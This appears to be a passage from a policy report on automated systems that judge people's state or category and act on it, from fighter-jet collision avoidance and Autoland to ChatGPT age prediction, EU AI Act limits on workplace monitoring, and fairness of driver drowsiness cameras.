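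### Aircraft that take over

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have had an automatic ground collision avoidance system since 2014. The system monitors the aircraft, not the pilot. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map and keeps calculating the last moment at which it could still avoid the ground. If the pilot has not acted by then, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control. The pilot can override it or switch it off.

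The system waits until almost the last moment so that an alert pilot has time to act first. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and if the system intervened earlier, it would get in their way and they would probably turn it off. Waiting also means the system doesn't have to make the difficult judgement of why the pilot hasn't acted, because the aircraft needs to climb whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else.

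The best-known rescue happened over Arizona in 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn. As the jet dived, his instructor shouted at him from another aircraft to recover. The system pulled the jet out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness and flew home. The Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, have credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. These rescues are stronger evidence than a driver's belief that a beep prevented a crash, because flight recordings show where the aircraft was heading. The system protects only against hitting the ground and depends on its map being correct.

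Garmin's Autoland takes over a small aircraft when its pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure. It chooses an airport, warns air traffic control by radio, lands and stops on the runway. A pilot who is able to fly can take back control by disconnecting the autopilot.

Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency was in December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system started automatically, announced over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the plane near Denver. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious, but decided to leave the system on. If so, the announcement was wrong, but the pilots still found the system useful.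 Autoland had treated the loss of cabin pressure as a sign that the crew was incapacitated. This was a sensible assumption because lack of oxygen can impair people before they notice it.

### Online services that sort their users

OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The software estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signs such as the age the user gave, how long the account has existed and the times of day the user is active. If the estimate is under 18 or uncertain, ChatGPT restricts some content, such as sexual role play and graphic violence. Adults can remove these restrictions by proving their age, for instance with a selfie that an outside company checks.

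Even a fairly accurate system of this kind would misjudge many adults. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the software detects 90 percent of them but also restricts 5 percent of adults. It would restrict 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the restricted users would be adults. Ten minors would still have the adult version. A lower threshold for restricting users would catch more minors but also make more adults choose between a restricted service and giving their picture to a company.

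The same request can come from a security engineer who wants to repair a program or a criminal who wants to break into it. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which started in February 2026, lets people who verify their identity get help with security work that the company's safeguards might otherwise block. Businesses can apply for access for a whole team.

Verification makes misuse riskier for the person doing it, because the company knows whom to exclude or report. But it doesn't show that someone is honest or competent, and someone using a stolen account can pass for its owner. Like the written rules that rank a developer's instructions above a user's, verification gives people permissions based on the category they belong to.

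### What the machines are estimating

| System | Main evidence | What it estimates | How a person can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness warning | Steering and lane position | Is the driver sleepy? | Silence the warnings |
| Distraction warning | Direction of gaze | Is the driver looking at the road? | Switch it off for that trip |
| Earlier braking | Gaze and closed eyes | Could the driver react in time? | Look back at the road, if distracted |
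| Ground collision avoidance | Flight path and terrain | Has the pilot failed to act? | Use the controls or switch it off |
| Autoland | Pilot's responses and cabin pressure | Can the pilot still fly? | Disconnect the autopilot |
| Age prediction | Account details and habits | Is the user under 18? | Prove age |
| Trusted access | Identity check | Who is the user? | Apply for verification |

These systems estimate a narrow part of a person's competence, or only a category that somebody has linked to risk. None of them estimates how good an alert person's judgement is. The car does not assess whether an attentive driver is skilled, and the fighter does not compare the pilot's plan with a better one.

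Their designers had practical reasons to stop there. A machine can detect closed eyes in seconds, and a driver whose eyes are closed cannot steer well, whatever their record. It would need many past decisions with known outcomes to estimate skill. Similarly, a camera above the foundry's inspection bench could detect when the inspector looked away from a casting, but not whether the inspector recognised a faint shadow as a crack.

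The aircraft and the braking system also intervene only when waiting would be dangerous. Waiting is rarely dangerous in the foundry, because work on castings can be delayed. An estimate that justifies an emergency landing may therefore be too weak to justify regularly overruling somebody at work.

### What European law allows at work

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre, for example, may not use software that analyses its staff's voices to detect annoyance.

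The Act does not count physical states such as pain or fatigue as emotions, and its introduction gives the example of detecting fatigue in professional pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. So the foundry could use a camera to check whether an inspector's eyes were closing. Unless it had a medical or safety reason, it could not use the camera to judge whether the inspector resented the job, even if resentful inspectors miss more cracks. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines interpret that exception narrowly, treating safety as the protection of life and health, so reducing waste would not be enough.

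The Act treats other kinds of worker monitoring as *high-risk*, which means they are legal but subject to strict duties. The high-risk category includes AI meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, or to assign tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. Software that scored each castings inspector and used the scores to decide who got which castings would probably qualify. Emotion recognition that falls under an exception to the ban is also high-risk.

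Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test for accuracy and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system, and must assign competent people to oversee it. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment.

A camera system that beeps when a lorry driver nods off is a safety device, but if the same alerts go to a manager who uses them to decide on bonuses, the system is also evaluating the driver. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review for Britain's driver and vehicle agency, reports that some systems added to fleet vehicles already send alerts to managers. It found no agreement in the industry on how to test these systems.

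### How people feel about monitoring at work

Surveys suggest that most people dislike close monitoring by AI. In a December 2022 survey of about 11,000 American adults, the Pew Research Center found that 61 percent opposed using AI to track workers' movements (*AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers*, 2023). Eighty-one percent thought workers would feel inappropriately watched if employers used AI to collect and analyse information about how they did their jobs, and 66 percent thought employers would misuse the information.

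These people were mostly judging an imagined system. The American Psychological Association's *2023 Work in America Survey* asked workers whether their employer monitored them with technology. Of those who said yes, 56 percent typically felt tense or stressed at work, compared with 40 percent of the others. Monitoring may cause stress, but employers may also monitor jobs that are already stressful, such as driving to a tight delivery schedule. The question also covered all monitoring technology, including simple cameras and software that don't use AI.

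The Subaru owners were much more positive, and 70 percent said they would want the system again. They had chosen their car, could turn the monitoring off and did not have to explain an alert to a manager. A lorry driver may have none of these advantages. The questions and the people were too different for the surveys to prove that control explains people's attitudes, but the gap in the results is a good reason not to assume that workers will accept a system because private drivers do.

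### Objections and the case for safety

The argument for monitoring drivers is that inattention kills people, including many who never agreed to take the risk. According to official US figures cited by Cox and colleagues, 3,275 people died in crashes involving distraction in 2023, and 633 died in crashes involving drowsiness. Both causes are hard to prove after a crash, and estimates they cite put the combined total at about 16,000 deaths a year. Even a modest reduction in these deaths would justify many unnecessary alerts.

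A serious objection is that the errors may fall mostly on certain people. Cameras can have trouble with narrow eyes, dark glasses or hair over the face, and Deans and colleagues report that making the systems work for everyone is still difficult. Averaging results across drivers can hide these failures. Suppose a drowsiness system detects 70 percent of episodes in six out of ten test drivers and none in the other four. Its average is 42 percent, so it could still pass the EU's test.

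The regulation offers another pass mark, under which about 95 percent of drivers should have a detection rate above 20 percent. This system would fail it. The European Commission prefers that option because it protects drivers more equally, but lets manufacturers use either. Euro NCAP is more specific about which drivers a system must work for, requiring manufacturers to cover all skin tones, ages from about 16 to 80 and a wide range of eye openings. Publishing error rates by group would let buyers and employers check how well a system works for each one.

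Another objection is that people lose some control. This objection is weak when a car brakes a fraction of a second earlier because the driver is looking at a phone, since the driver isn't using that control and others could die if the car waited. It is much stronger when a machine restricts a competent person for a long time because of a guess. For example, an adult mistaken for a minor may have to send a selfie to use a chatbot normally, or a driver may lose shifts because a camera misreads their eyelids, though neither did anything to cause the error.

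Distrust can also become mutual. In *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don't trust them* (Doyle, 2026), safety experts warn that drivers switch off assistance systems that are inaccurate. A manufacturer could respond by making the switch harder to find, but that might irritate drivers further and teach them to trick the sensor. The fighter's designers found a better solution by making the system intervene so late that a capable pilot rarely noticed it. Carmakers cannot copy this completely, because a warning has to leave the driver time to react. But once a driver has acknowledged the first distraction warning, Euro NCAP lets the car stop repeating it if the car also intervenes, which it can do by braking earlier.

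Who receives the estimate may matter as much as how accurate it is. A false alarm that goes only to the driver is a brief irritation, but fifty in a manager's file can look like a pattern of carelessness, even though the driver's glasses may have caused them all. A haulage company could keep ordinary alerts in the cab and send the manager only those that suggest the driver fell asleep. Before acting on one, the manager should watch the recording with the driver and ask what happened.
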